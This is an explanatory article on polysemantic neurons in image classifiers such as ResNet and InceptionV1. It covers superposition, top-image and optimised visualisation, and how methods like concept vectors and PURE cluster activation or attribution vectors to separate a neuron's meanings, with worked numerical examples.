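# Separating the meanings of polysemantic neurons in image classifiers by clustering attributions

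## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and returns a label such as "tabby cat" or "lampshade". It computes the label using many layers of small computing units called neurons. One way to explain a classifier is to describe what each neuron detects, such as fur or wheels. A short description works for many neurons, but others respond strongly to two or more things with no obvious connection. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, after words with several meanings, and call a neuron with a single meaning monosemantic.

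*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example of such a neuron in a ResNet, a widely used type of image classifier. Some of the images that activate neuron 2 most strongly show hairy dogs, and the others show mazes.

When a neuron responds to several unrelated things, any explanation that names the neuron is ambiguous. Suppose a tool reports that the network called a picture "komondor" (a dog with a coat like a mop) largely because of neuron 2. The network may have picked up the coat or something in the background that resembled a maze, and the neuron's name doesn't show which. Dreyer and colleagues add that when one meaning dominates, people can overlook the other entirely. Automatic labelling has the same problem. The system in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) writes one description per neuron by default, even though many neurons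 in the middle layers of ResNet-50 encode several unrelated concepts. A modified version keeps several labels if they differ enough.

The problem is worse for anyone tracing the computation from one neuron to the next. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single link between them amounts to 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

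### What a neuron computes

ResNets are convolutional networks. A photograph enters as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and each layer turns the grids it receives into a new stack of grids, called channels. To fill one cell of a channel, the network takes a small window on the layer below, multiplies every number in the window by a weight, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero, a step called ReLU. The window covers all the channels in the layer below, and each of them has its own weights, 25 if the window is five cells by five. Activity in an earlier channel raises the total where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative. The network applies the same weights at every position, so a channel that responds to fur has high values wherever the picture has fur. Real networks add refinements but keep this basic design.

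Most papers on separating meanings use "neuron" or "unit" for the whole channel, and reduce it to one number per picture by taking its maximum or mean over all positions. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential article on what the parts of a network respond to, however, uses "neuron" only for a single cell of the grid.

The layers that feed a neuron are upstream of it. A circuit is the part of the network, channels and the connections between them, that computes a given feature. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit for cars in InceptionV1, a classifier from Google. Its car neuron takes input from upstream channels that detect car windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom.

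### Top images and optimised visualisations

Researchers can't tell directly from a neuron's weights that it responds to, say, hairy dogs, so they look for images that activate it. They get these images in two ways, and both are called "feature visualisation", which causes some confusion.

The simpler way is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones with the highest activation. For each neuron, Dreyer and colleagues rank the images in the test set of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, by the neuron's maximum activation over positions and keep the top 100. A neuron often responds to a small part of the picture, so they trace the activation back to the pixels responsible for it, smooth the result, and crop the picture to the region above a low threshold. Without the crop, a person or program comparing the pictures would mostly be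 comparing backgrounds.

A neuron's top images can miss a second meaning that activates it less strongly. Say dogs drive a neuron to an activation of 10 and mazes only to 6. With enough dogs in the collection, the top 100 images may not include a single maze. ImageNet makes this more likely because it has about a hundred breeds of dog. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) note in *DUNE* that taking more images helps, because a longer list covers a broader range of activation strengths and may bring in more of the neuron's concepts. But a longer list can't include a concept that is missing from the collection. Top images also show everything else in the scene, including things that merely tend to accompany whatever the neuron responds to.

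The other way is to make a picture from scratch, called an optimised visualisation, starting from random noise. Because the network is differentiable, a program can compute whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the neuron's activation. It changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that does, then repeats the process. Without constraints, this produces fine-grained static that activates the neuron very strongly but doesn't look like anything, so researchers add constraints, for instance by shifting, rotating or rescaling the picture a little before each step. The advantage over photographs is that everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation or because of the constraints.

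The procedure usually returns only one picture, though, and that picture may show only one of the neuron's meanings. *Feature Visualization* gives an example where a single picture misleads even though the neuron isn't polysemantic. The plain optimised picture for a unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 has eyes and downward curves, and a viewer would conclude that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. The article then optimises several pictures at once, with a penalty for resembling each other. Some of these have no eyes, and fur texture is the better description. The photographs that activate the unit include one of a spoon whose colour and texture are similar to those of dog fur.

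The same method applied to mixed4e 55, a unit in a later layer, produces pictures of cats, foxes and cars. Pushing the pictures to differ can also add unrelated objects, such as eyes, so one stray object in one picture is weak evidence that a unit has a second meaning.

Unit 55 became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, but its descriptions differ. In 2017 it was described as responding to two types of animal face and to car bodies. *Zoom In*, written three years later by some of the same people, lists cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. At that stage, people listed a neuron's meanings by eye.

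### Meanings and facets

Cat faces and cat legs raise an awkward question. Are those two meanings, or two parts of one?

A neuron that responds to different things with a shared meaning is usually called "faceted". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, gives the example of a cutlery neuron that activates for knives, forks and spoons. A neuron that activates for both dice and poetry is instead polysemantic. The paper calls this distinction "currently a subjective definition", since nobody has defined what counts as a shared meaning.

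There is still no agreed definition. The glossary in *Zoom In* uses "multifaceted" for any feature that responds to several different cases, and treats polysemantic features as a special case. The formal definition in the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, requires that two distinct concepts both activate the neuron strongly, and that changing those activations changes the model's behaviour on both concepts. This causal test makes the definition stricter than the older usage, but it is also looser because it drops the word "unrelated". Read literally, it would count the cutlery neuron as polysemantic, since knives and forks are distinct concepts.

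Most people accept that the cat and car neuron has no common theme. If it responded to sleekness, an example from AISafety.info, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but it doesn't. People disagree about whether every neuron that looks polysemantic would pass such a check, or whether some encode one abstract concept that humans fail to recognise.

### Superposition, and features that don't line up with neurons

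The best-known explanation for why training produces such neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons. We can treat the activations of a layer's neurons as the coordinates of a point, and each feature as a direction in the same space. A layer with 2,048 neurons then gives a space of 2,048 dimensions, which has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles.

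In a made-up example, two neurons represent three features. A dog gives the activations (1, 0), a maze gives (0, 1) and a car gives (0.7, 0.7), so each neuron responds to two of the three. The next layer can receive (0.7, 0.7) either because the picture contains a car or because it contains both a faint dog and a faint maze. As long as dogs and mazes rarely appear in the same photograph, the network can treat these activations as a car and will rarely be wrong.

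Olah and colleagues found something like this in InceptionV1. One layer has a pure car neuron, but the next layer has none and spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. They propose that sharing saves neurons for more important tasks, and that it works because the network seldom needs to tell cars and dogs apart within one picture. Since the network had a pure car neuron and then mixed the car feature with others, they suggest that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate".

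Superposition also predicts that polysemantic neurons should be more common in later layers. Later layers hold higher-level features, which are rarer. Far fewer photographs contain a floppy ear than contain an edge, for example. Rare features seldom appear in the same image, so letting them share neurons causes little interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studies superposition in very small networks, reports that InceptionV1 does have more polysemantic neurons in its later layers.

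The other explanation is that features may not line up with single neurons, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. If we change the example so that a dog gives (1, 0.5), a maze gives (0.5, 1), and there are no other features, both neurons respond to both things and so look polysemantic. But the layer has two neurons for two features, and we can recover each feature exactly. The strength of the dog, for example, is 4/3 times (first neuron minus half the second). *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, says more generally that a network can represent features as combinations of neurons even where its architecture gives individual neurons a special role.

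ReLU gives features a reason to line up with individual neurons. It acts on each neuron separately, so two features that share a neuron can interfere with each other. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* therefore describes it as surprising that features would fail to line up with neurons in layers that apply such a function. Still, Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the network has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

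Polysemanticity and superposition are often confused. Polysemanticity can be observed in a single neuron with a set of images, while superposition is a claim about a whole layer, and establishing it requires identifying more features than the layer has neurons. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) says only that superposition may cause some of the polysemantic neurons found in practice. Finding that neuron 2 responds to dogs and mazes therefore doesn't establish whether superposition is the cause, but methods that try to separate the dogs from the mazes can be applied without settling this.

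### Sorting the pictures

Researchers separate a neuron's meanings by sorting its top images into groups, usually with an algorithm called k-means. They represent each image as a point, given by a list of numbers, and choose the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k initial centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It returns k groups even if the points don't form k distinct clumps.

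The clusters depend on which numbers represent each image. One choice is a semantic embedding, a vector from a separate model that places similar images close together. The two most common models are CLIP and DINOv2. OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with text to place each image near its description, so researchers can use it to compare images with words as well as with other images. Meta trained DINOv2 on images alone. Neither model uses the classifier under study, so their embeddings show how similar two images are but not why a particular neuron fired.

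Researchers can use these tools to estimate roughly how common polysemantic neurons are. Dreyer and colleagues took the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, used k-means to split each neuron's cropped top images into two groups by their CLIP embeddings, and compared distances within the groups with distances between them. For most neurons, images were slightly closer within groups than between them, as expected, because k-means always finds two groups. The difference was much larger for a few hundred neurons, which are likely polysemantic, though no sharp boundary separates them from the rest.

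In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) build a polysemanticity score by multiplying three factors: how well a neuron's top patches separate into groups, how well the groups match the dataset's class labels, and how clearly CLIP can attach a phrase to each group. They compare each factor with a chance level. In ResNet-50, the last block of layers scores much higher than the block before it, which agrees with the prediction from superposition. This is weak support, because neurons close to the output tend to follow class labels anyway, and that alone would raise the score. The chance level for the first factor is also odd. Gupta and Kumar compute it by rotating all the embeddings together, which preserves every distance between them, so the "random" version should separate into groups just as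 well as the real one.

Another option is to represent each image by the classifier's internal activity. An activation vector lists the activations of all the channels in a layer, whether or not they affect the neuron being studied. An attribution vector lists how much each upstream channel contributed to that neuron's activation for one image. In the simplest case, the contribution is the channel's activation times its weight into the neuron. An aeroplane in the corner of a dog photograph may activate several upstream channels, but if their weights into neuron 2 are close to zero, their entries in its attribution vector will also be close to zero.

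Attribution vectors are worth clustering if each meaning of a neuron depends on a different set of earlier channels. Neuron 2, for example, might respond to dogs through channels for fur and snouts, and to mazes through channels for parallel walls and corners. Dreyer and colleagues hypothesize that several circuits share one neuron in this way. Two years later, Bağcı and colleagues describe this as an assumption that prior work has established, which overstates the support for it, because the earlier paper also starts by assuming it. In practice, both groups examine only the part of each circuit in the layer directly below the neuron.

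Dogs and mazes look different, so they produce different activity upstream and at least somewhat different attributions. The hypothesis also requires that the attribution vectors form separate clusters and that the clusters correspond to different meanings, which needs testing. The vectors might not separate, because an upstream channel can itself be polysemantic and carry signals for both dogs and mazes. A single meaning might also produce several clusters. For example, Olah and colleagues traced a dog-head detector in InceptionV1 that receives signals for left-facing and right-facing heads along two mirrored pathways, which stay separate over three layers and inhibit each other before they join. Clustering this detector's attributions could well produce two groups that both represent dog heads.

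## Grouping a neuron's top images by appearance or by layer activity

Researchers clustered neurons' top images years before anyone clustered attributions. A 2016 method does this to improve visualisations made by optimisation, and a 2023 method does it to find a separate direction in activation space for each of a neuron's meanings.

### Multifaceted feature visualisation

An optimised visualisation is often muddled when a neuron responds to different-looking cases of the same thing. A bell pepper neuron has to respond to red, yellow and green peppers, and nothing in particular steers an optimiser that starts from noise towards just one colour. It may start forming a red pepper in one corner and a green one in another. Restarting from different noise usually produces the same picture.

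Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, got round this by starting from a blurred average of photographs instead of noise. They used a variant of AlexNet, an early image classifier with eight layers. Its last layer, fc8, has one neuron for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the layer before it, fc7, has 4,096 neurons. For the "bell pepper" neuron in fc8, the procedure is:

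1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs labelled "bell pepper" through the network and record the activations of all 4,096 neurons in fc7 for each one.
2. Shorten each list from 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the lists vary most and keeps only the position along those.
3. Place the photographs on a flat map with t-SNE, an algorithm that tries to keep similar items next to each other.
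4. Run k-means on the map with k set to 10.
5. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run the usual optimisation, starting from that average.

The averages are blurry, but they show the colours and rough layout of one facet, which is usually enough to steer the optimiser. Nguyen and colleagues also tried starting from a blend of two photographs from different clusters. The optimiser mostly produced one facet or the other, rarely a mixture.

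The pictures for the bell pepper neuron include a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers together, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Those for the "grocery store" neuron show rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park.

Grouping images by fc7 activity broadly groups them by appearance, because a layer so close to the output reflects the objects, setting and colours of the whole photograph. The grouping doesn't use the neuron under study. For class neurons, even the photographs are chosen by label rather than by how strongly they activate the neuron. The clusters for the bell pepper neuron therefore show how photographs of bell peppers differ from each other, and only the final optimisation uses the neuron itself.

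That final step sometimes gave a picture that didn't match its cluster. One of the ten clusters contained stuffed peppers, but the optimiser didn't reproduce the stuffing. A separate run that started from photographs of stuffed and cut-open peppers produced a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the neuron may not respond to stuffing, or that whole peppers are so common that the optimiser drifts towards them. If the neuron doesn't respond to stuffing, stuffed peppers are a real group among the photographs but not a facet of the neuron.

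Neurons in the hidden layers have no class label, so Nguyen and colleagues took the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that most activated each hidden neuron and grouped them by the activity of the neuron's own layer. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers they showed quite different scenes.

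The method failed in fc6 and fc7. The clusters for one fc6 neuron contained turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks, but the optimiser produced nearly the same picture from every starting point, something like a turtle wearing goggles. Nguyen and colleagues traced the neuron's activation back to the pixels in two ways, but couldn't tell whether it mixes unrelated concepts or responds to a round outline that occurs in most of the images.

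They also set the number of facets by hand, and describe finding the true number automatically as an open question.

### Concept vectors

Nguyen and colleagues mostly studied facets of a single concept, whereas O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, set out to separate unrelated meanings. They reasoned that if dogs and mazes both activate a neuron, they probably activate different sets of other neurons in the same layer. A direction that combines many neurons, which they call a concept vector, could then pick out mazes alone, even if no single neuron does.

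They tested this on Inception V3, a later relative of InceptionV1, with 130 random ImageNet photographs per class. They chose Mixed 7b, a late layer with 2,048 channels, and averaged each channel over all positions, giving each photograph an activation vector of 2,048 numbers. For a given neuron, they took the 100 photographs with the highest activation and measured the straight-line distance between every pair of their activation vectors.

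O'Mahony and colleagues next ran agglomerative clustering, which starts with every photograph as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds the least spread within clusters. Each merger has a height, which is larger when the two clusters are less alike. They stopped merging at a height of 15 and counted the remaining clusters.

They ran k-means on the same vectors with this count as k, because the cluster centres make outliers easy to remove. They also dropped any cluster left with fewer than five photographs. For a remaining cluster of n photographs with activation vectors a₁ to aₙ, the mean is m = (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n, and the concept vector is m divided by its length. Any photograph can then be scored by how far its activation vector extends in the direction of the concept vector.

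O'Mahony and colleagues use neuron 35 as their main example. Its top images show apples and sports, plus three dominated by a net-like pattern. The threshold of 15 gave three clusters, and any threshold between about 16 and 28 would have given two. After removing outliers, they dropped the net cluster because it had fewer than five photographs, which left one concept vector for apples and one for sports. The photographs that score highest along each vector do show that concept. They also made optimised visualisations. The neuron's was unrecognisable, but the apple vector's showed round shapes with a dent for the stalk, and the sports vector's showed large green areas like playing fields.

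The separation is convincing, but it covers only 52 of the original 100 photographs. The cleaning removed the other 48, including those with nets. The nets may have been a stray feature of a few photographs, or a third meaning that activates the neuron less strongly and so rarely reaches the top 100. A rule that discards small clusters can't distinguish these cases.

Neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes. At a threshold of 15, its top images formed two clusters, one of scuba divers and one of general scenes such as coral. Above about 17, the two clusters merged. O'Mahony and colleagues accept that divers and coral aren't entirely different concepts and suspect they are facets of one concept. The algorithm treats facets and separate meanings the same way, so whether neuron 1 counts as having one concept or two depends on the user's threshold.

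The merging height does seem to be somewhat informative. Apples and sports merge at about 28, much higher than divers and coral. A threshold of 20 would split neuron 35 and leave neuron 1 whole, as most people would probably want. But nobody could have picked 20 without first looking at the photographs, and O'Mahony and colleagues tune the threshold for each layer.

The results for other neurons are easier to accept. Neuron 5 split into peacocks and vans, and neuron 27 responded to toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog. Neuron 13, which responds to dark backgrounds, and neuron 16, which responds to elliptical shapes in many categories of object, did not split. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed in this layer, though a threshold that separates divers from coral will tend to raise that count.

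Some of their measurements add little evidence. Photographs of apples are further from sports photographs than from each other, but the clustering used those same distances to form the groups. Photographs in a cluster also align much better with the cluster's concept vector than with the neuron's own direction, as expected, because the concept vector is their average.

### Eight people and ten questions

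The test with human participants is more informative because they judged the images without using the distances. Eight people took part, three of them experts in the field. To avoid cherry-picking, the questions used concepts from the layer's first eight neurons and images picked at random from those scoring highest along each vector.

In four questions, participants had to spot an intruder, an image belonging to a different concept vector, among images that scored highly along one vector. All eight participants found it every time. In another four questions, they saw a set of images with a label and judged whether the label fitted. They agreed that it did 97% of the time. The only dissenter, one of the experts, preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy". In the last two questions, participants wrote their own labels.

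Getting 32 out of 32 by guessing is very unlikely, so the images in those four questions clearly looked coherent to people. But all eight people answered the same four questions, so their answers test only four sets of images. If only half of all the vectors this method finds gave coherent images, four vectors picked at random would all be coherent one time in sixteen. The label questions are weaker evidence, because accepting a suggested label is easier than coming up with the same one independently.

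The test also didn't include groups formed by another method, such as sorting the photographs with CLIP, and participants might have done nearly as well with those. It tested only whether people see a common theme, so the theme they saw may not be what activated the neuron.

### Activity from the rest of the picture

Distances between activation vectors can mislead because the vectors also record activity that is irrelevant to the neuron under study. In a hypothetical example, a layer has channels for fur, walls and aeroplanes, and the aeroplane channel has nothing to do with the neuron. An image of a dog gives (5, 0, 0), a dog with an aeroplane behind it gives (5, 0, 6), and a maze gives (0, 3, 0). The two dog images are 6 apart, but the first dog and the maze are only √34, or about 5.8, apart. Clustering would therefore tend to group the first dog with the maze instead of the other dog.

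Dreyer and colleagues found a real case in neuron 1028 of one of their ResNets, which responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its top images also contain aeroplanes or boats, which make the activation vectors differ even though the vegetation looks much the same. They also report failures when many of a neuron's top images belong to a single class, such as custard apples. The activation vectors for that class are so similar that the class forms one cluster and all the other images form the other.

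Averaging over positions, as O'Mahony and colleagues do, also favours large things in the selection of the top 100 photographs. A texture that covers the whole picture can have a higher average than a small object that activates a few cells very strongly. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, compared two rankings of images for a channel in VGG-16, another classifier. The top images ranked by the sum over all positions had a maritime theme, while those ranked by the single strongest cell mostly showed the legs of long-haired dogs.

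Achtibat and colleagues regard the dog legs as misleading, because the channel matters most for predicting classes such as coral reef and scuba diver. But the channel could have two meanings, one spread out and one concentrated, and a method that starts from either ranking alone might be unable to separate them.

They prefer to rank images by how much the channel contributed to the network's prediction. Another VGG-16 channel responds to cars and coarse patterns. Its strongest activations for the pattern came from fruit and vegetables such as bananas and artichokes, but when they ranked images by contribution, the top images for the pattern showed alligators and crocodiles instead. So even when the most activating images are separated correctly, they can give a poor idea of what the network uses a neuron for.

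### Cropping the top images

Whole photographs mislead people as well as algorithms. Achtibat and colleagues show one channel's top images, which include a bird with a bright red spot on its head. A viewer naturally looks at the spot, but the channel was responding to the stripes on the bird's breast. Another channel's top images include a field of flowers, but that channel was responding to some red and orange pots near the bottom left corner. Achtibat and colleagues say in a footnote that they were distracted themselves.

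To fix this, they find the cell where the channel is most active and crop the photograph to its receptive field, the region that can affect the cell. This works well in early layers, where receptive fields are small. In later layers a receptive field can cover the whole photograph, so they also need to know which pixels inside it mattered.

For this they use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the cell's activation among the cells in the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels to produce a heatmap. They smooth the heatmap with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its surroundings, and then black out the parts of the photograph where the heatmap is below 40% of its maximum. Without smoothing, this would leave isolated pixels instead of a recognisable piece of the photograph.

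Dreyer and colleagues use the same procedure with a threshold of 1% of the heatmap's maximum instead of 40%, which keeps more of the surroundings. They smooth heavily for the images in their figures, with a filter of size 51, and darken the irrelevant parts. They use a filter of size 5 for the images they give to CLIP and DINOv2 and don't darken anything, because those models may not have been trained on images with dark patches and could embed them oddly.

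Cropping takes less computation if it uses the channel's own grid of activations instead of a heatmap. The system in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* does this with Otsu's method, a standard way to choose the threshold that best separates an image's foreground from its background. It draws a box around each active region and keeps the largest boxes that don't overlap too much. One photograph can therefore yield several crops, which is useful if it contains both a dog and a maze. These crops are less precise, because a late layer's grid is much coarser than the photograph and, as Achtibat and colleagues point out, enlarging it to fit introduces blur.

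Either kind of crop shows where the neuron responded, but not what it responded to there. A crop of a red, round apple could come from a neuron that detects red, roundness or apples, and only the neuron's other top images can help decide which. A crop made from a heatmap also inherits any errors in the heatmap.

Cropping a photograph for display also doesn't change the vectors used to cluster it. O'Mahony and colleagues computed their vectors from whole photographs, as did Dreyer and colleagues. But Dreyer and colleagues, and later Bağcı and colleagues, clustered attribution vectors instead of the activation vectors that O'Mahony and colleagues used.

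## Grouping a neuron's top images by attribution

PURE, short for "purifying representations", is the method Dreyer and colleagues developed for clustering attribution vectors. They applied it to neurons in the second-to-last layer of three networks: ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. For a single neuron, the procedure is:

1. Take the neuron's top 100 images from the ImageNet test set.
2. For each of these images, work backwards from the neuron to the layer below to compute the attribution vector.
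3. Run k-means on the 100 attribution vectors. The main experiments use two clusters.
4. Keep the centre of each cluster, known as its centroid. Each centroid defines a virtual neuron, which is meant to stand for one of the neuron's meanings.
5. For a new image, compute the attribution vector in the same way and assign the image to the nearest centroid.

Step 2 is a backward pass that stops after a single layer, whereas a heatmap needs a pass all the way down to the pixels. Step 2 therefore takes only slightly more computation than recording activations. Dreyer and colleagues' published code computes the attributions in advance, so trying a different number of clusters means rerunning only k-means.

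The network stays the same, so neuron 2 still outputs one number, whether the picture shows a komondor or a maze. The user then assigns the image to virtual neuron 2a (hairy dogs) or 2b (mazes), whichever has the nearest centroid. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* that researchers can't simply make an optimised visualisation of a virtual neuron, because it isn't part of the network. Their method avoids this problem by changing the network's connections. DUNE, by Bağcı and colleagues, also changes the connections. It divides a neuron's incoming weights among several new units according to clusters of the neuron's attribution vectors, and the rebuilt network computes the same outputs as the original.

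### Computing the attributions

PURE's attributions come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the technique behind the heatmaps used for cropping. Suppose the upstream layer has n channels with activations a₁ to aₙ, and the neuron's weights for them are w₁ to wₙ. The neuron's pre-activation, its total before ReLU, is

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

where b is the bias, a constant that the network learned in training. LRP starts with an amount of "relevance" R at the neuron, normally the neuron's own activation, and divides it among the upstream channels in proportion to their terms in the sum:

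Rᵢ = (wᵢaᵢ / z) × R

The neuron is active on all its top images, so ReLU leaves z unchanged and R equals z. They therefore cancel, and channel i receives wᵢaᵢ, its weight times its activation.

In practice, Dreyer and colleagues use a simpler formula, in which A is the neuron's activation after ReLU:

Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂A/∂aᵢ

The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which the neuron's activation rises as channel i's activation rises. When z is positive, raising aᵢ by a small amount d raises A by wᵢ × d, so the gradient is wᵢ. Again Rᵢ = wᵢaᵢ. Adding these up over all the channels gives

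R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ = z − b

The entries of the attribution vector therefore add up to the pre-activation minus the bias, which is the same for every image and so can't distinguish between them. For example, if two channels have activations 3 and 2, both weights are 1 and the bias is −1, the pre-activation is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The attributions are 3 and 2, which add up to 4 − (−1) = 5.

Some versions of LRP, including the general rule that Dreyer and colleagues start from, leave the bias out of the denominator. The attributions then add up to z, so the 3 and 2 become 2.4 and 1.6. All the entries for an image change by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same.

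The two formulas also agree over several layers. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) proved this for networks with piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU, provided the denominators include the biases. Suppose channel i feeds a middle neuron j with weight w, and j feeds the neuron under study with weight v. The middle neuron receives relevance v × aⱼ and passes the fraction w × aᵢ / aⱼ of it to channel i. The aⱼ cancels, so channel i receives w × v × aᵢ. Since w × v is the gradient along that path, adding up all the active paths gives the activation times the full gradient.

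Using the gradient also avoids a numerical problem. LRP can divide by a number close to zero, so programs add a small constant to the denominator. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that the size of this constant is somewhat arbitrary, and that the gradient formula doesn't need one because it contains no division.

Batch normalisation complicates the weights slightly. A ResNet applies it after each convolution, and once training is over, it multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) merges the convolution and the normalisation into a single linear layer before applying LRP. The gradient includes the multiplication automatically.

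Each channel is a grid, but the attribution vector has only one number per channel, so Hesse and colleagues multiply activation by gradient at every position and add up the results. They take the gradient of the neuron's activation summed over all positions, so every part of the picture where the neuron is active contributes. Taking the gradient of the activation at the neuron's strongest position instead would restrict the attribution to the small window that feeds that position. This would fit PURE's choice of top images better, because Dreyer and colleagues rank images by the activation at the strongest position.

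Gradients can also miss an input's effect, which led Shrikumar and colleagues to develop an alternative that compares each activation with its value on a reference input. In one of their examples, two inputs switch off a ReLU neuron, which lowers the network's output from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradient through the inactive neuron is zero, so neither input gets any credit for the drop. PURE has a related weakness, even though it goes back only one layer. It always gives an upstream channel with zero activation an attribution of zero, even if the channel has a large negative weight and the neuron could fire only because the channel was inactive.

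### Dogs, mazes and sky

A small made-up example shows why multiplying by the weights can change the clusters. A neuron takes input from five upstream channels, for fur, snouts, walls, corners and sky. Its weights are 1 for the first four channels and 0 for sky, and its bias is 0. Four images activate the upstream channels as follows:

| Image | Fur | Snout | Wall | Corner | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
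| Dog with sky | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Dog without sky | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maze with sky | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Maze without sky | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The neuron's activation is 5 for all four images, so its output alone doesn't distinguish them. Each row of the table is an activation vector. To turn it into an attribution vector, we multiply each entry by the neuron's weight for that channel, which replaces the nines with zeros and leaves everything else as it was. The distances between the images are then:

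| Pair of images | Between activation vectors | Between attribution vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The two dogs | √83 ≈ 9.1 | √2 ≈ 1.4 |
| The two mazes | √83 ≈ 9.1 | √2 ≈ 1.4 |
| Dog and maze, both with sky | √26 ≈ 5.1 | √26 ≈ 5.1 |
| Dog and maze, both without sky | √26 ≈ 5.1 | √26 ≈ 5.1 |
| Dog and maze, only one with sky | √107 ≈ 10.3 | √26 ≈ 5.1 |

K-means scores a grouping by the total squared distance from the points to the centres of their groups, and the lowest total is best. For a group of two points, this is half the squared distance between them. With activation vectors, grouping by sky gives a total of 26 and grouping dogs with dogs gives 83, so the best two clusters are images with sky and images without. With attribution vectors, grouping by sky still gives 26, but grouping dogs with dogs gives only 2.

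K-means can get stuck at a worse grouping if its initial centres are poorly chosen. If they are the dog with sky and the maze with sky, it separates dogs from mazes by luck, even on the activation vectors. Running it from several starting points and keeping the result with the lowest total squared distance to the centres gives the grouping by sky.

The grouping still works if the weight for sky is small but not zero. At 0.1, the nines become 0.9 and the two dogs are still only 1.7 apart. The best grouping switches to sky once the weight exceeds about 0.54. At that weight, the sky adds about 4.9 to the neuron's activation, nearly as much as the dog or the maze, so the neuron does respond to sky and grouping by it is reasonable.

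PURE would classify new images using the centroids (2.5, 2.5, 0, 0, 0) for dogs and (0, 0, 2.5, 2.5, 0) for mazes. Suppose a photograph of a dog beside a wall under an open sky gives the activations (3, 3, 1, 0, 9). Its attribution vector is (3, 3, 1, 0, 0), which is 1.2 from the dog centroid and 5.1 from the maze centroid, so PURE assigns it to dogs.

A picture of a dog inside a maze, with activations (2, 2, 2, 2, 0), is 2.9 from both centroids, but the rule still assigns it to one of them. A picture of only sky has an attribution vector of zeros and is also equally far from both. The neuron isn't active for that picture, so it makes sense to check the neuron's activation before assigning an image to a meaning.

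### Which layer is upstream in a ResNet

In the example, everything the neuron receives comes from one layer. The ResNets in Dreyer and colleagues' experiments are less simple. A ResNet groups its convolutions into blocks, and a skip connection carries each block's input past the convolutions and adds it to their output, channel by channel. The last block of ResNet-50 takes in 2,048 channels, reduces them to 512, applies another convolution to those 512, and expands the result to 2,048 again. The skip connection then adds the block's original 2,048 channels, and a ReLU follows. A neuron in the second-to-last layer therefore has the pre-activation

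z = w₁a₁ + … + w₅₁₂a₅₁₂ + b + s

where a₁ to a₅₁₂ are the activations of the 512 channels inside the block, and s is the activation of the channel with the neuron's own number in the block's input.

Dreyer and colleagues describe the upstream layer only as the next one down, which could mean the 512 channels inside the block or the 2,048 channels that enter it. The skip connection affects the attributions differently in each case.

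If the upstream layer is the 512 channels, each attribution is again a weight times an activation, but the attributions add up to z − b − s, which omits whatever arrives through the skip connection. Suppose a picture of a dog drives the neuron to 10, and 7 of this comes through the skip connection. The attribution vector then describes only what the last block added, and the images cluster according to that part. The clusters might still separate dogs from mazes, since the 512 channels probably respond differently to the two. But if the network recognised them mostly in earlier blocks, the vector would show little of how it did so.

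If the upstream layer is the 2,048 channels that enter the block, the backward pass follows every route through the convolutions and the skip connection, and leaves out only the biases along the way. However, the input channel with the same index as the neuron gets extra attribution, because the skip connection gives it a direct route with a weight of 1. If that channel already responds to both dogs and mazes, its entry will be large for both and won't help to separate them.

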